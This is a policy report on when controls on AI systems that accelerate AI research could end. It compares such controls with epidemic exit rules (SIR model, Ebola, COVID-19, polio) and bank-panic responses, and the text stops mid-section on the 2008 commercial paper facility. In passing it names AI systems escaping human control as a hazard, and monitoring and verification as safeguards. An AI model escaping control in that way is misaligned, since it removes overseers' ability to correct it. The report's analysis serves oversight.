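# Why warnings about AI acceleration have no natural end point, and what could end the controls they trigger

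## The argument and the terms it uses

AI acceleration is the speeding up of AI progress because AI systems do a growing share of AI research. Leading AI companies now report it inside their own laboratories, and some of their leaders want limits on it. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the rival company Anthropic, similarly argued that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up.

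Suppose a government acts on such calls and restricts the use of AI to speed up AI research. It might cap the computing power that AI agents can use for experiments, or require a licence before a company uses a new model to develop its successor. It would also need to decide when the restrictions should end. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on AI systems that develop AI, lists this among the things that any credible pause has to settle in advance, along with what triggers the pause and who adjudicates.

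For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewers defined a "red line" as a limit that, if crossed, should trigger a big response by developers or governments. This definition covers how the response starts but not how it ends, an easy omission to make.

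According to the argument examined here, AI will offer no natural moment for the authorities to withdraw emergency measures. Epidemics and bank panics seem to offer one, when infections fall or depositors stop queuing.

### Hazard, risk, warning and control

Disaster planners distinguish between hazard, exposure, vulnerability and risk. A hazard is a source of possible harm. Exposure is who and what lies within its reach. Vulnerability is how badly the hazard would hurt those it reaches, given their defences. Risk combines all of these into how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Planners sometimes write risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, though nobody can give the terms exact values. The formula shows that a large hazard poses little risk if it reaches nobody, or if the people it reaches are well protected.

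A warning is an alert about a hazard, and a control is a limit placed on people's actions because of that hazard. The trigger is the condition that starts a warning or control, and the exit criterion is the condition under which the authorities end it.

On a beach in heavy surf, the surf is the hazard. The swimmers are exposed to it, and their vulnerability depends on how well they swim and whether a lifeguard is on duty. The risk is the chance that someone drowns. A red flag is a warning, which informs swimmers but doesn't prevent them from entering the water. Closing the beach is a control. The town might close it when waves pass two metres (the trigger) and reopen it once they have stayed below one metre for three hours (the exit criterion). A sensible town would set the reopening height below the closing height so that the beach doesn't open and close all afternoon.

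Such a beach usually reopens because the sea has calmed. But the town could also reopen it while the surf is still high by roping off a sheltered stretch and posting more lifeguards, which would reduce exposure and vulnerability without changing the hazard. Or it might reopen the beach after learning that the dangerous current runs well away from where people swim.

An acceleration warning is an alert from an official body or a company that AI is speeding up AI research beyond a stated threshold. A control is a binding or voluntary limit on AI research, training, a company's internal use of its models, or their release. The hazard is harder to define than it is for a surf warning. It includes AI systems that escape human control and systems that help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. It may include progress so fast that nobody has time to check the systems it produces.

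### What it means for AI to automate AI research

Anthropic describes two kinds of work in building an advanced model. Engineers write code, run the computing infrastructure and oversee training, while researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. Automating AI research means handing this work to AI systems, which happens gradually. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected roughly the same path, in which AI tools first make each researcher faster, then take over whole sub-tasks while people set the direction, and finally run complete research cycles without people.

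An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 falls between the middle and the end of that path. The company gave a group of AI agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

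Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next. Writers differ on how much has to happen before the term applies. Anthropic reserves it for a system that could design and develop its successor entirely by itself, and wrote that it had not reached that point. Amodei uses it for the feedback loop itself, which he says has already started. The broader sense is more useful here because controls could start long before AI systems can build their successors without people.

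### Current measurements

Published figures on automation measure quite different things, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

The best-known measure comes from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software and AI research, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Anthropic notes that METR put its model Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. That was near the top of what METR's tasks could then measure. The 16 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model runs. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that take people far longer than the original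 ones. It finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The measure is also weighted towards tasks that a computer can mark. The models did worse when METR tried some tasks that call for judgement. In two of these, Newsroom America reports, the models designed no new evaluations that METR's staff found useful for their own work, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

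OpenAI measures how often its agents finish a real research task without human help, which is closer to daily work. The figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Both the success rates and the task lengths are estimates. The figures also depend on what researchers choose to delegate. If they handed over harder work, the success rate could stay the same even as the agents improved.

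In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an estimate of the share of the company's research and development that its model Claude leads. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, explains the method. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the work from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI working entirely alone). At level 4, the AI does most of the task from a general instruction and people only supervise. By this method, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work reached level 5. The estimate could be wrong because the scale has only six levels and the grader is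 the model being studied, though a constant bias could hardly produce so steep a rise.

None of these figures shows how much faster AI progress has become. A company could automate a quarter of its tasks and gain little speed if progress still had to wait for the remaining tasks. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had historically. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. The gain came mainly from AI assisting researchers, not from AI making major contributions on its own. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

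Doubling the pace of progress also requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast, because testing new ideas takes computing power, which faster labour doesn't supply. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates that human labour would have to speed up very roughly tenfold, which is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. AI can therefore make a laboratory's researchers ten times faster while only doubling its pace of progress.

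### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Governments normally end emergency measures when the hazard recedes.
2. Epidemics and bank panics do recede.
3. AI capability does not. It persists, and it compounds, because each system helps to build a more capable one.
4. So the exit criterion for a control on AI-driven AI research cannot be that the hazard has receded.
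5. It has to rest on something else: safeguards that have matured, verification, or a changed view of the threat.

The second step relies on the idea of a self-limiting hazard, which is a hazard that uses up what sustains it. An infection spreading through a town, for example, leaves fewer and fewer people to infect. AI research doesn't seem to run down in this way, because a more capable model is itself an input to the next round of research.

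The fifth step needs three more definitions. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a capability, such as training that makes a model's aims match its developers' intentions, monitoring of what the model does, filters against misuse, or security that keeps thieves from copying it. Verification means checks that let an outside party confirm what a developer or a state is doing. A threat model is an account of who or what could cause harm, by what steps, and how likely each step is. In the beach example, the extra lifeguards are a safeguard, and the discovery about the current corresponds to a new threat model. Verification has no counterpart there because it addresses suspicion between rivals, which AI developers have and beach towns don't. A government might keep a control in force mainly because it could not tell whether others had stopped.

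### Level and rate

The third step makes two claims. "Persists" is about the level of capability, meaning how capable AI systems are at a given time. "Compounds" is about the rate at which that level is rising, and acceleration is an increase in that rate.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score, can illustrate both levels and rates. An example of a level is the score of about 154 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro received in November 2025. For rates, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change falling around April 2024. Levels are easier to establish. A test can show fairly reliably that one model is better than another, but a claim about speed also requires that a five-point gain means the same thing at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

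Time horizons are also easy to misread because they grow by multiplication. Even a constant doubling time gives a curve that bends sharply upwards, so acceleration here means a doubling time that gets shorter. Anthropic cites a fall in the doubling time from about seven months to about four, which would raise the horizon's yearly growth from a factor of about 3.3 to about 8.

The distinction matters because either quantity can trigger a control. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold on the rate, which it calls "dramatically accelerated progress". By Cotra's summary, the threshold requires that overall capability is growing, or that the company expects it to grow, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that the automation of research is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in the autumn of 2026 that it might meet the threshold imminently.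 Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it.

An exit criterion could mirror this trigger, so that the control ends when progress returns to its old speed. Suppose an index stands at 160 and is rising by 20 points a year, twice the normal pace, when a government imposes a control that slows the rise to 10 points a year. Two years later the index stands at 180, and the criterion is met because the pace is normal. Lifting the control may be reasonable if the danger was that progress would outrun the people who check it. But if the danger was what a system at 160 could do, the government would be lifting the control when the hazard is greater than when it acted. An exit criterion based on the index's level has the opposite problem, because it could be met only if AI systems became less capable.

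The same findings can also support a claim about level more strongly than a claim about rate. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.

### Which steps need testing

Steps 2, 3 and 5 are empirical claims, and any of them could be wrong. The claim that epidemics and panics recede is partly historical. Officials may have lifted past emergency measures because the hazard shrank, or because vaccines and deposit guarantees had made a lasting hazard tolerable. If the second reason was common, epidemics and panics serve more as precedents for AI than as contrasts to it.

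The claim about AI needs separate tests for the level of capability and its rate of growth, since capability might well persist while its acceleration fades. To justify the proposed grounds for lifting controls, someone has to show that a government could recognise mature safeguards, that verification can catch a developer who cheats, and that a revised threat model reflects new evidence and not just fatigue with the control. The list of grounds may also be incomplete, since governments sometimes drop a measure because its burden has become too great, even though the danger has not diminished.

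## How epidemics decline and how health emergencies are declared over

The idea that epidemics recede by themselves comes largely from a simple mathematical model in which a wave of infection ends because too few people are left to infect. William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published its original form in 1927, and epidemiologists still start from it. Real epidemics follow the model only in part, and officials have often ended health emergencies on other grounds.

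### The wave in the standard model

The model sorts a population into people who are susceptible (they can still catch the disease), infected (they can pass it on) or recovered (they are immune). Let s, i and r be the shares of the population in each group, so that s + i + r = 1. Two numbers determine how fast people move between the groups. The first, β, is how many others one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. The second, γ, is the rate at which infected people recover, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. Three equations then describe the epidemic:

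- ds/dt = −βsi. The susceptible share falls as infected people meet susceptible people.
- di/dt = βsi − γi. The infected share grows with new infections and shrinks with recoveries.
- dr/dt = γi. Everyone who stops being infected joins the recovered.

The ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people one patient infects in a population where nobody is immune. If each patient infects 0.25 people a day and stays infectious for ten days, R0 is 2.5.

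Substituting R0 into the second equation gives di/dt = γi(R0s − 1), so infections rise while R0s is above 1 and fall once s drops below 1/R0. With an R0 of 2.5, they start to fall when the susceptible share drops below 40%. A patient still meets as many people as before, but more than 60% of them can no longer catch the disease, so each patient infects fewer than one other person on average.

The 60% includes people who are still ill. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives i = 1 − s + ln(s)/R0 for an epidemic that starts from a handful of cases. At s = 0.4 this puts about 23% of the population in the infected group, with 37% already recovered. All those patients go on infecting others while the wave shrinks, so it overshoots the threshold. Setting i to zero gives the total share z that an unchecked wave infects:

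z = 1 − e^(−R0z)

For an R0 of 2.5, the wave infects about 89% of the population, and about a third of those infections come after the peak.

This wave is a self-limiting hazard because it ends without anyone having to decide anything. If a vaccine had made 60% of people immune beforehand, the same threshold would have been met and the wave could not have started. Immunity has the same effect in the equations whether it comes from infection, as a by-product of the hazard, or from vaccination, as a safeguard.

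### How a wave can return

The model's wave ends for good only because recovered people stay immune and nobody new enters the population. Births slowly refill the susceptible group, and waning immunity refills it faster. If immunity in the example lasts a year on average, the susceptible share settles at 40% and the infection never disappears. About 1.6% of people are infected at any time, and the average person catches it again about every 20 months. Epidemiologists call a disease that persists like this endemic.

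A new variant can make many recovered people susceptible again within weeks. After the unchecked wave, 11% of people are still susceptible. If a variant could reinfect half of those who had recovered, that share would rise to about 55%, well above the 40% at which infections start to grow.

Infections can also fall because people change their behaviour. If people halve their contacts, whether from fear or because the government orders it, R0 effectively falls from 2.5 to 1.25, and the wave fades after infecting 37% of the population. An official who looks only at case numbers would think the epidemic was over. But 63% of people are still susceptible, and if contacts return to normal, each new patient will infect about 1.6 others. Falling infections can therefore mean that too few susceptible people remain to sustain the epidemic at normal levels of contact, or that the control is working.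 The fall by itself justifies lifting the control only in the first case.

### Ebola and the 42-day rule

Ebola outbreaks normally end while almost everyone is still susceptible. The current epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is the second-largest on record. It had caused over 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths by 24 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026). Yet the virus has reached only a tiny fraction of the people in the eight affected provinces. Vaccination could not have protected the rest at the outset. When the World Health Organization (WHO) raised the alarm in May, its *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) noted that no approved vaccine or treatment existed for this species of the virus.

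Health workers end such outbreaks by breaking every chain of infection. They isolate patients, trace the people those patients met and watch them for 21 days, the longest time the virus is thought to take to cause symptoms. Uganda, where travellers brought in the same virus in May, stopped its outbreak this way. In these cases the hazard recedes because of the controls, which can then be lifted safely because a broken chain does not restart by itself. Any new case has to come from an undetected infection, a survivor who still carries the virus, an animal or another country.

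Officials declare an Ebola outbreak over when 42 days, twice the maximum incubation period, have passed without a new case. WHO's *Are the Ebola outbreaks in Nigeria and Senegal over?* (2014) adds the condition that the country must be actively searching for cases throughout, because otherwise the absence of reported cases could simply mean that nobody is looking.

In *Optimizing the timing of an end-of-outbreak declaration*, Hart, Buckingham and colleagues (2024) assessed how safe the rule is. They calculated the chance of further cases from the dates of the recorded cases, the usual delay between one patient's symptoms and the next patient's, and how widely patients differ in the number of people they infect. For two past outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the remaining risk on the day officials declared them over was 0.12% (eight cases in Likati in 2017) and 0.01% (130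 cases in Équateur in 2020). If officials had accepted a 1% risk, they could have declared the first outbreak over 12 days earlier and the second 23 days earlier.

In *A Quantitative Framework for Defining the End of an Infectious Disease Outbreak* (2020), Djaafara, Imai and colleagues tested the 42-day rule on simulated outbreaks. By contrast, they found that the wait was too short and the rule too sensitive to unreported cases. They proposed a preliminary declaration 63 days after the last known patient fell ill, followed by 90 days of enhanced surveillance.

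The two proposals are closer than they look, because the 42 days start only when the last patient recovers or dies. Officials waited 52 days from that patient's first symptoms in Likati and 67 days in Équateur. A 63-day rule would have delayed the first declaration by 11 days and brought the second forward by four. The main disagreement is about how far to trust the case count, and waiting longer is a fairly crude way to make up for poor surveillance.

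Even with an exact number of days, someone has to decide when the count starts. allAfrica's *Uganda Declares End of 2026 Ebola Outbreak* (2026) reported that Uganda's health minister declared the country free of Ebola on 28 July 2026. He counted 42 days from 16 June, when the last Ugandan patient left hospital. Another patient was discharged on 16 July, but the minister left him out because he was a Congolese man who had arrived hidden in a lorry and had no known contacts in Uganda. WHO and the African Union's health agency waited until 27 August, 42 days after that patient's discharge, to announce the end, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Uganda ends Ebola outbreak following completion of 42-day countdown* (2026). The minister's reasoning had some basis, since a patient with no contacts leaves no chain of transmission to follow, but it also let the government announce good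 news a month earlier.

Quiet periods have misled officials before. WHO first declared Liberia free of Ebola in May 2015, but the virus returned twice, as WHO's *Latest Ebola outbreak over in Liberia* (2016) recounts. One reason is that survivors can carry the virus long after they recover. *Ebola Virus Infection Associated with Transmission from Survivors* describes 13 occasions on which it spread from them. Investigators first noticed most of these because the cases were isolated, in places Ebola had not reached before or where it had long since stopped spreading. Some of this transmission is sexual, and *Potential Impact of Sexual Transmission on Ebola Virus Epidemiology* points out that sexual transmission can continue even when susceptible people are too thinly spread for ordinary transmission. In the current epidemic, according to Xinhua's *WHO warns Ebola outbreak in DR Congo remains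 concerning amid rising infections* (2026), the Congolese district of Mahagi reported new infections after about 90 days without a case, which is more than twice the standard wait.

### Ending an international emergency

A country's declaration that its outbreak is over is separate from WHO's decision to end an international emergency. According to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), Uganda has been free of Ebola since August, and Kenya and Nigeria have begun their own 42-day counts. The international emergency continues because the virus is still spreading widely in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

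The rules for such emergencies are in the International Health Regulations, a treaty that covers nearly every country. Its members amended it in 2024, and the changes took effect for most of them in September 2025. A public health emergency of international concern has to meet three criteria:

1. The event is extraordinary.
2. It endangers other countries through the international spread of disease.
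3. It may require a coordinated international response.

WHO's Director-General, currently Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, decides whether an event meets the criteria for a health emergency. A committee of outside experts advises him, and he consults the affected countries. He also decides when the emergency is over, with the same advice and consultation, and an affected country can propose ending it. In May 2026, Tedros declared the Ebola emergency before the committee had met, which no Director-General had done before, according to remarks published by WHO (2026).

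In this report's terms, the declaration is a warning. It comes with temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. National governments, rather than the declaration, impose controls such as border and school closures, and they can lift them on their own timetable.

The amendments added a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency. The Council of the EU's *International Health Regulations (2005)* reproduces the definition, which requires that a disease is spreading widely across countries, or is at high risk of doing so, and that it is overwhelming health systems, or could soon do so. A pandemic emergency could therefore end because hospitals had gained the capacity to cope, even if the disease was still as widespread. Tedros decided that the Ebola epidemic did not reach this level.

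None of the three basic criteria requires a disease to disappear before the emergency can end. An event may stop being extraordinary because people have got used to it, or stop needing a coordinated response because each country can manage alone.

WHO used some of this discretion when it ended the West African Ebola emergency on 29 March 2016. By then, Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had each completed the 42 days and a further 90 days of enhanced surveillance, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Ebola No Longer a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2016). Those periods applied only to the original chains of transmission. New clusters were still appearing, and WHO expected more, but the three countries had shown that they could stamp them out quickly, according to *WHO declares end to Ebola public health emergency* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre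 at the University of Minnesota. So the emergency ended partly because the hazard had shrunk and partly because the defences against what remained had been shown to work.

### COVID-19

WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency in January 2020. It kept the emergency in place three years later, in its *Statement on the fourteenth meeting* (2023), and ended it on 5 May 2023, after its emergency committee's next meeting. Tedros, WHO's director-general, told reporters that the pandemic had been on a downward trend for more than a year, which had already let most countries return to life as it was before (Gumbrecht, Howard and McPhillips, *WHO says Covid-19 is no longer a global health emergency*). Many governments had therefore lifted their controls well before WHO withdrew the warning.

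The downward trend that WHO cited in the report accompanying the decision was in deaths, hospital admissions and admissions to intensive care. WHO did not cite a fall in infections, which would have been hard to prove because countries were reporting much less surveillance data than before. The committee acknowledged that the virus was still circulating widely and evolving, and would continue to do so. WHO still assessed the global risk as "high".

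WHO gave three main reasons why the danger to health had nonetheless fallen:

- Most people had some immunity, from infection, vaccination or both.
- The Omicron variants then circulating were no more virulent than earlier Omicron variants.
- Doctors had become better at treating patients.

The first and third reasons concern vulnerability. Only the second concerns the hazard itself, and it is just that the virus had not got worse. The decision to end the emergency therefore rested mainly on people being better protected from a virus that was still present.

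Vaccines contributed a good deal to that protection. Countries had given 13.3 billion doses, and 82% of adults over 60 and 89% of health workers had completed their first course. But the phrase "infection, vaccination, or both" also includes people made immune by the wave itself, as in the epidemic model. WHO did not estimate how much each had contributed. COVID-19 is therefore an awkward precedent for either side of the argument about AI. Its hazard was partly self-limiting, but millions of people died as infections built up immunity, and that immunity reduced the harm without eliminating the virus.

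Health-system capacity mattered less than immunity. WHO said the emergency had prompted countries to improve their coordination, surveillance and clinical care, but it also listed gaps they still had to close. Tedros worried that access to life-saving treatment was still unequal.

The committee applied the three criteria and concluded that COVID-19 was no longer an unusual or unexpected event. That finding alone is weak grounds for ending an emergency, because almost any hazard stops being unexpected if it lasts long enough. The fall in deaths justified the decision. Without it, the committee would have been declaring the emergency over merely because everyone was used to it. There was a real temptation to do so, as Tedros mentioned growing pandemic fatigue at the same meeting, and the committee discussed the drawbacks as well as the benefits of keeping the emergency going.

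WHO also took steps to preserve the protections that justified ending the emergency. Many countries were using vaccines and tests under an emergency authorisation, so the committee asked what would happen to these products. WHO answered that it would keep the authorisation procedure open and that COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, would keep supplying funded doses through 2023. It urged governments to move COVID-19 vaccination into their routine programmes and said that the Director-General could reconvene the committee if the situation worsened.

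### HIV and polio

HIV fits the picture of a receding epidemic even less well. The body does not clear the virus, so no group of recovered, immune people can protect everyone else. Untreated people can pass it on for the rest of their lives. Treatment can suppress the virus enough to prevent sexual transmission, but the virus usually rebounds when a patient stops, so treatment has to continue. Health services have greatly reduced deaths with drugs and testing, and they have no date on which they expect to stop providing them.

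HIV offers little evidence about how emergencies end, however, because WHO never declared one for it. *COVID-19 is no longer a Public Health Emergency of International Concern*, an explainer from the vaccine alliance Gavi, lists HIV among several long-running global epidemics without that status. When the 2005 version of the Regulations created the present emergency system, HIV had been spreading around the world for more than two decades. It was no longer sudden, and health services already treated it as a permanent task.

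Polio is the reverse case, an emergency that has continued after most of the hazard has passed. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status* records that WHO declared the emergency on 5 May 2014 and that the committee has reviewed it regularly since. At its 45th meeting, in May 2026, the committee unanimously found that the spread of polio was still an international emergency. WHO announced a further three-month extension on 25 August, according to The Kabul Tribune's *WHO Extends Global Polio Emergency as Afghanistan and Pakistan Remain Endemic*.

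Polio remains a health emergency even though wild poliovirus is endemic in only two countries, while the virus that causes COVID-19 circulates almost everywhere without one. Health officials accepted that COVID-19 would stay and asked whether people could live with it. They aim to eradicate polio, so even a small amount of remaining virus matters, particularly because it can travel. After an outbreak in Israel, the committee noted that even well-vaccinated countries can have pockets of unprotected children in which the virus spreads (WHO, 2022).

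In the same report, the committee acknowledged concerns about how long the emergency had lasted and said it was important to explore alternatives under the Regulations. It then recommended extending the emergency by another three months. Regular review has not ended the polio emergency. Each time, the committee has had to ask whether the virus could still spread between countries, and the answer is likely to be yes while any of the virus survives.

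## How bank panics end and how emergency lending is withdrawn

A bank panic can end faster than an epidemic because it spreads an expectation, which people can revise overnight. But panics rarely end without help. The standard model of a bank run has no equivalent of the shrinking pool of susceptible people that makes an epidemic wave decline.

### Why a sound bank can fail

Bank deposits are liquid, meaning that depositors can withdraw them in full at any time. Banks lend most of this money to borrowers who will repay over years. These loans are illiquid, because a bank that has to sell them in a hurry gets less than they would eventually have earned. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) showed how this mismatch can destroy a bank even when its loans are good.

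Their model has three dates. People deposit their money at the first date, and the bank invests it in a project that pays off fully only at the third. At the second date, each depositor learns privately whether they need their money now or can wait. The bank can't check who really needs the money, and it pays people in the order they arrive.

*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives an example in which 100 people each deposit $1 in a bank. The bank invests the money in a project that doubles it by the third date but returns only the original sum if stopped early. The bank knows that 25 depositors will need their money early, but not which ones. It promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws at the second date and divides what is left at the third among those who waited. If only the 25 withdraw at the second date, the bank pays them $32. The remaining $68 doubles to $136, and the other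 75 people get $1.81 each. Cautious people who don't yet know whether they will need their money early prefer this to investing alone, which would pay them $2 if they could wait but only $1 if they couldn't.

Now consider a depositor who can wait. If a share f of all depositors withdraws early, each person who waits receives

2(1 − 1.28f)/(1 − f)

so the right choice depends on what everyone else does:

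| Depositors who withdraw early | Payment to each person who waits | Better choice for someone who can wait |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 | Wait |
| 40 | $1.63 | Wait |
| 60 | $1.16 | Withdraw |
| 70 | $0.69 | Withdraw |
| 79 or more | Nothing | Withdraw |

If 56.25% of depositors withdraw, waiting and withdrawing both pay $1.28. If depositors expect fewer withdrawals, those who can wait do so, and the bank survives. If they expect everyone to withdraw, they all do, and the bank can pay only the first 78 in full.

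Both outcomes are stable. A depositor who expects 27 withdrawals instead of 25 still waits, and one who expects 97 instead of 100 still runs. A bank moves from one outcome to the other only when nearly all depositors see something and know that the others have seen it too. Diamond gives the example of a newspaper story about the bank's poor performance, which could start a run even if many readers knew the story was wrong.

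A bank run, unlike an epidemic wave, gets stronger as it goes on, because each withdrawal leaves less money for the depositors who wait and gives them more reason to withdraw too. Without intervention, the run in this example stops only when the bank has nothing left. The depositors receive $100 in total instead of $168, because the bank has to stop the whole project early.

### Stopping a run

A bank run can end with the bank's failure. On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank in California announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw about $100 billion more on 10 March, according to *The Federal Reserve's Response to the 2023 Banking Turmoil* (Arseneau, Klee and colleagues, 2025). Regulators closed the bank around midday on 10 March. The closure ended the run on Silicon Valley Bank but not the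 panic, and customers of Signature Bank in New York withdrew a fifth of its deposits that same day.

A bank can also suspend payments. If the bank in the example refuses to pay anyone after the 25th withdrawal, everyone who waits is sure to get $1.81, so nobody who can wait has a reason to run. If depositors believe the bank will do this, it never has to. But a real bank doesn't know how many people need their money. If 35 do, and it stops at 25, ten people with bills to pay get nothing.

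Deposit insurance avoids this problem. The government promises to pay each depositor in full whatever the others do, and it can back the promise with taxes. Diamond and Dybvig show that the promise can cost nothing if people believe it, because then they don't run. A central bank can achieve much the same by lending to the bank, which then doesn't have to sell its loans at a loss. But central banks usually decide case by case whether to lend, and depositors may run if they doubt that the bank will get a loan.

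Suspending withdrawals, insuring deposits and central-bank lending all work by changing what depositors expect. A run consists of depositors acting on those expectations, so a believable safeguard can remove the hazard altogether, whereas no safeguard eliminated the virus that causes COVID-19.

Changing expectations is not enough, however, if the bank really has lost the money. In an older account, which Diamond and Dybvig trace to the economist Irving Fisher and contrast with their own, depositors run because the bank's assets no longer cover what it owes. Silicon Valley Bank fits this account at least as well as theirs. Rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds, and Arseneau and colleagues attribute the run to the bank's weak finances. The authorities calmed depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature by protecting every deposit, including those above the insurance limit.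 This cost the federal insurance fund $16.3 billion.

### Whether panics subside on their own

The United States before 1914 is the closest thing to a test, because it had neither a central bank nor federal deposit insurance. Banks regularly responded to panics by suspending payments.

In October 1907, a failed attempt to corner the shares of a copper company set off runs on several New York trust companies. The banker J. P. Morgan organised loans to some of them, and the Treasury placed government money in New York banks. Banks in much of the country then limited how much cash they would pay out. Customers could still pay each other by cheque, and banks settled their debts with certificates issued by their clearing houses. Brokers in New York sold cash at a premium of up to about 4% over cheques. By early January 1908 the premium had gone and most banks were paying out cash normally again.

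The runs of the 1930s lasted far longer. They came in waves from autumn 1930, and about 9,000 banks failed from 1930 to 1933. The Federal Reserve, which Congress had created partly in response to the panic of 1907, could have lent to troubled banks but lent little. Its existence may even have made matters worse. Diamond and Dybvig say their results fit a claim by the economic historians Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz that the Federal Reserve prevented banks from suspending payments as they once had.

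President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country on 6 March 1933. According to Diamond and Dybvig, this bank holiday was more severe than any of the earlier suspensions. After a week, the government began to reopen the banks it judged sound, and customers brought back much of the cash they had withdrawn. Federal deposit insurance started the following January.

The panic of 1907 passed in under three months without a central bank or deposit insurance. This is weak evidence that panics subside on their own, because banks had suspended payments and Morgan and the Treasury had supplied money. The panics of the early 1930s kept returning despite a central bank. They did fade between outbreaks, which is some evidence that fear subsides without intervention, or at least that the weakest banks fail first.

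The comparison has other problems. The later runs took place during a depression that was ruining the banks' borrowers, so depositors had more reason to fear than in 1907. According to a critique of Diamond and Dybvig from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the crisis of 1933 was a run on the dollar, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York ran short of gold and pressed for a national bank holiday. Deposit insurance would have done little for people who wanted gold because they expected the dollar to lose value.

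The second step of the argument about AI therefore needs qualifying. Bank panics often recede within weeks, but usually because someone stops them. The government lifted the bank holiday almost at once but has kept deposit insurance ever since. By the Cato Institute's count, the number of countries with explicit national deposit insurance schemes rose from 20 to 87 in the two decades after Diamond and Dybvig's paper.

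### The slump outlasts the panic

The economic damage lasts much longer than the panic. Reinhart and Rogoff (2014), in *Recovery from Financial Crises*, traced real income per head before and after 100 systemic banking crises, which affect a country's banking system as a whole. Income took an average of about eight years to return to its pre-crisis level, and the median was about six and a half years. The average is higher because a minority of recoveries were very slow. In 45% of the cases, the economy began to recover and then shrank again.

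These figures do not isolate the harm done by panics, because reckless lending usually precedes a banking crisis and some of the slump would probably have followed even without a bank run. Treating a return to the pre-crisis level as recovery also understates the loss, since income would normally have grown over those years.

The Federal Reserve closed several of its main crisis lending programmes in February 2010, before the slump had ended. American unemployment was still close to 10%, but the run that the programmes were meant to stop was over. If officials had waited for income per head to recover, they might have kept the programmes open for years longer.

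### A facility that lost its borrowers

Emergency lending can shrink on its own if the lender sets the right interest rate. The usual rule, which the journalist Walter Bagehot popularised in 1873, is to lend freely against good security but at a high interest rate. In a panic, banks and companies will pay that rate because nobody else will lend to them. Once other lenders return and offer lower rates, borrowers switch to them.

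The Commercial Paper Funding Facility of 2008 worked this way. Commercial paper is short-term debt that companies sell to investors and normally replace with new debt when it falls due. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, there was effectively a run on the commercial paper market. Investors pulled their money out of the funds that bought much of this paper. Companies could then borrow mostly for only a few days at a time, and each time they risked finding no buyer.

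The Federal Reserve announced the facility on 7 October 2008 and began buying three-month paper on 27 October. It charged 2 percentage points above a benchmark for expected interest rates on unsecured paper, and 3 points above it on asset-backed paper. These rates were close to what investors were charging that month for one-month paper, which was 1.88 points above the benchmark for highly rated financial companies and 2.56 points for asset-backed paper. By December 2009, investors were charging 0.38 and 0.86 points, while the facility's price had not changed.

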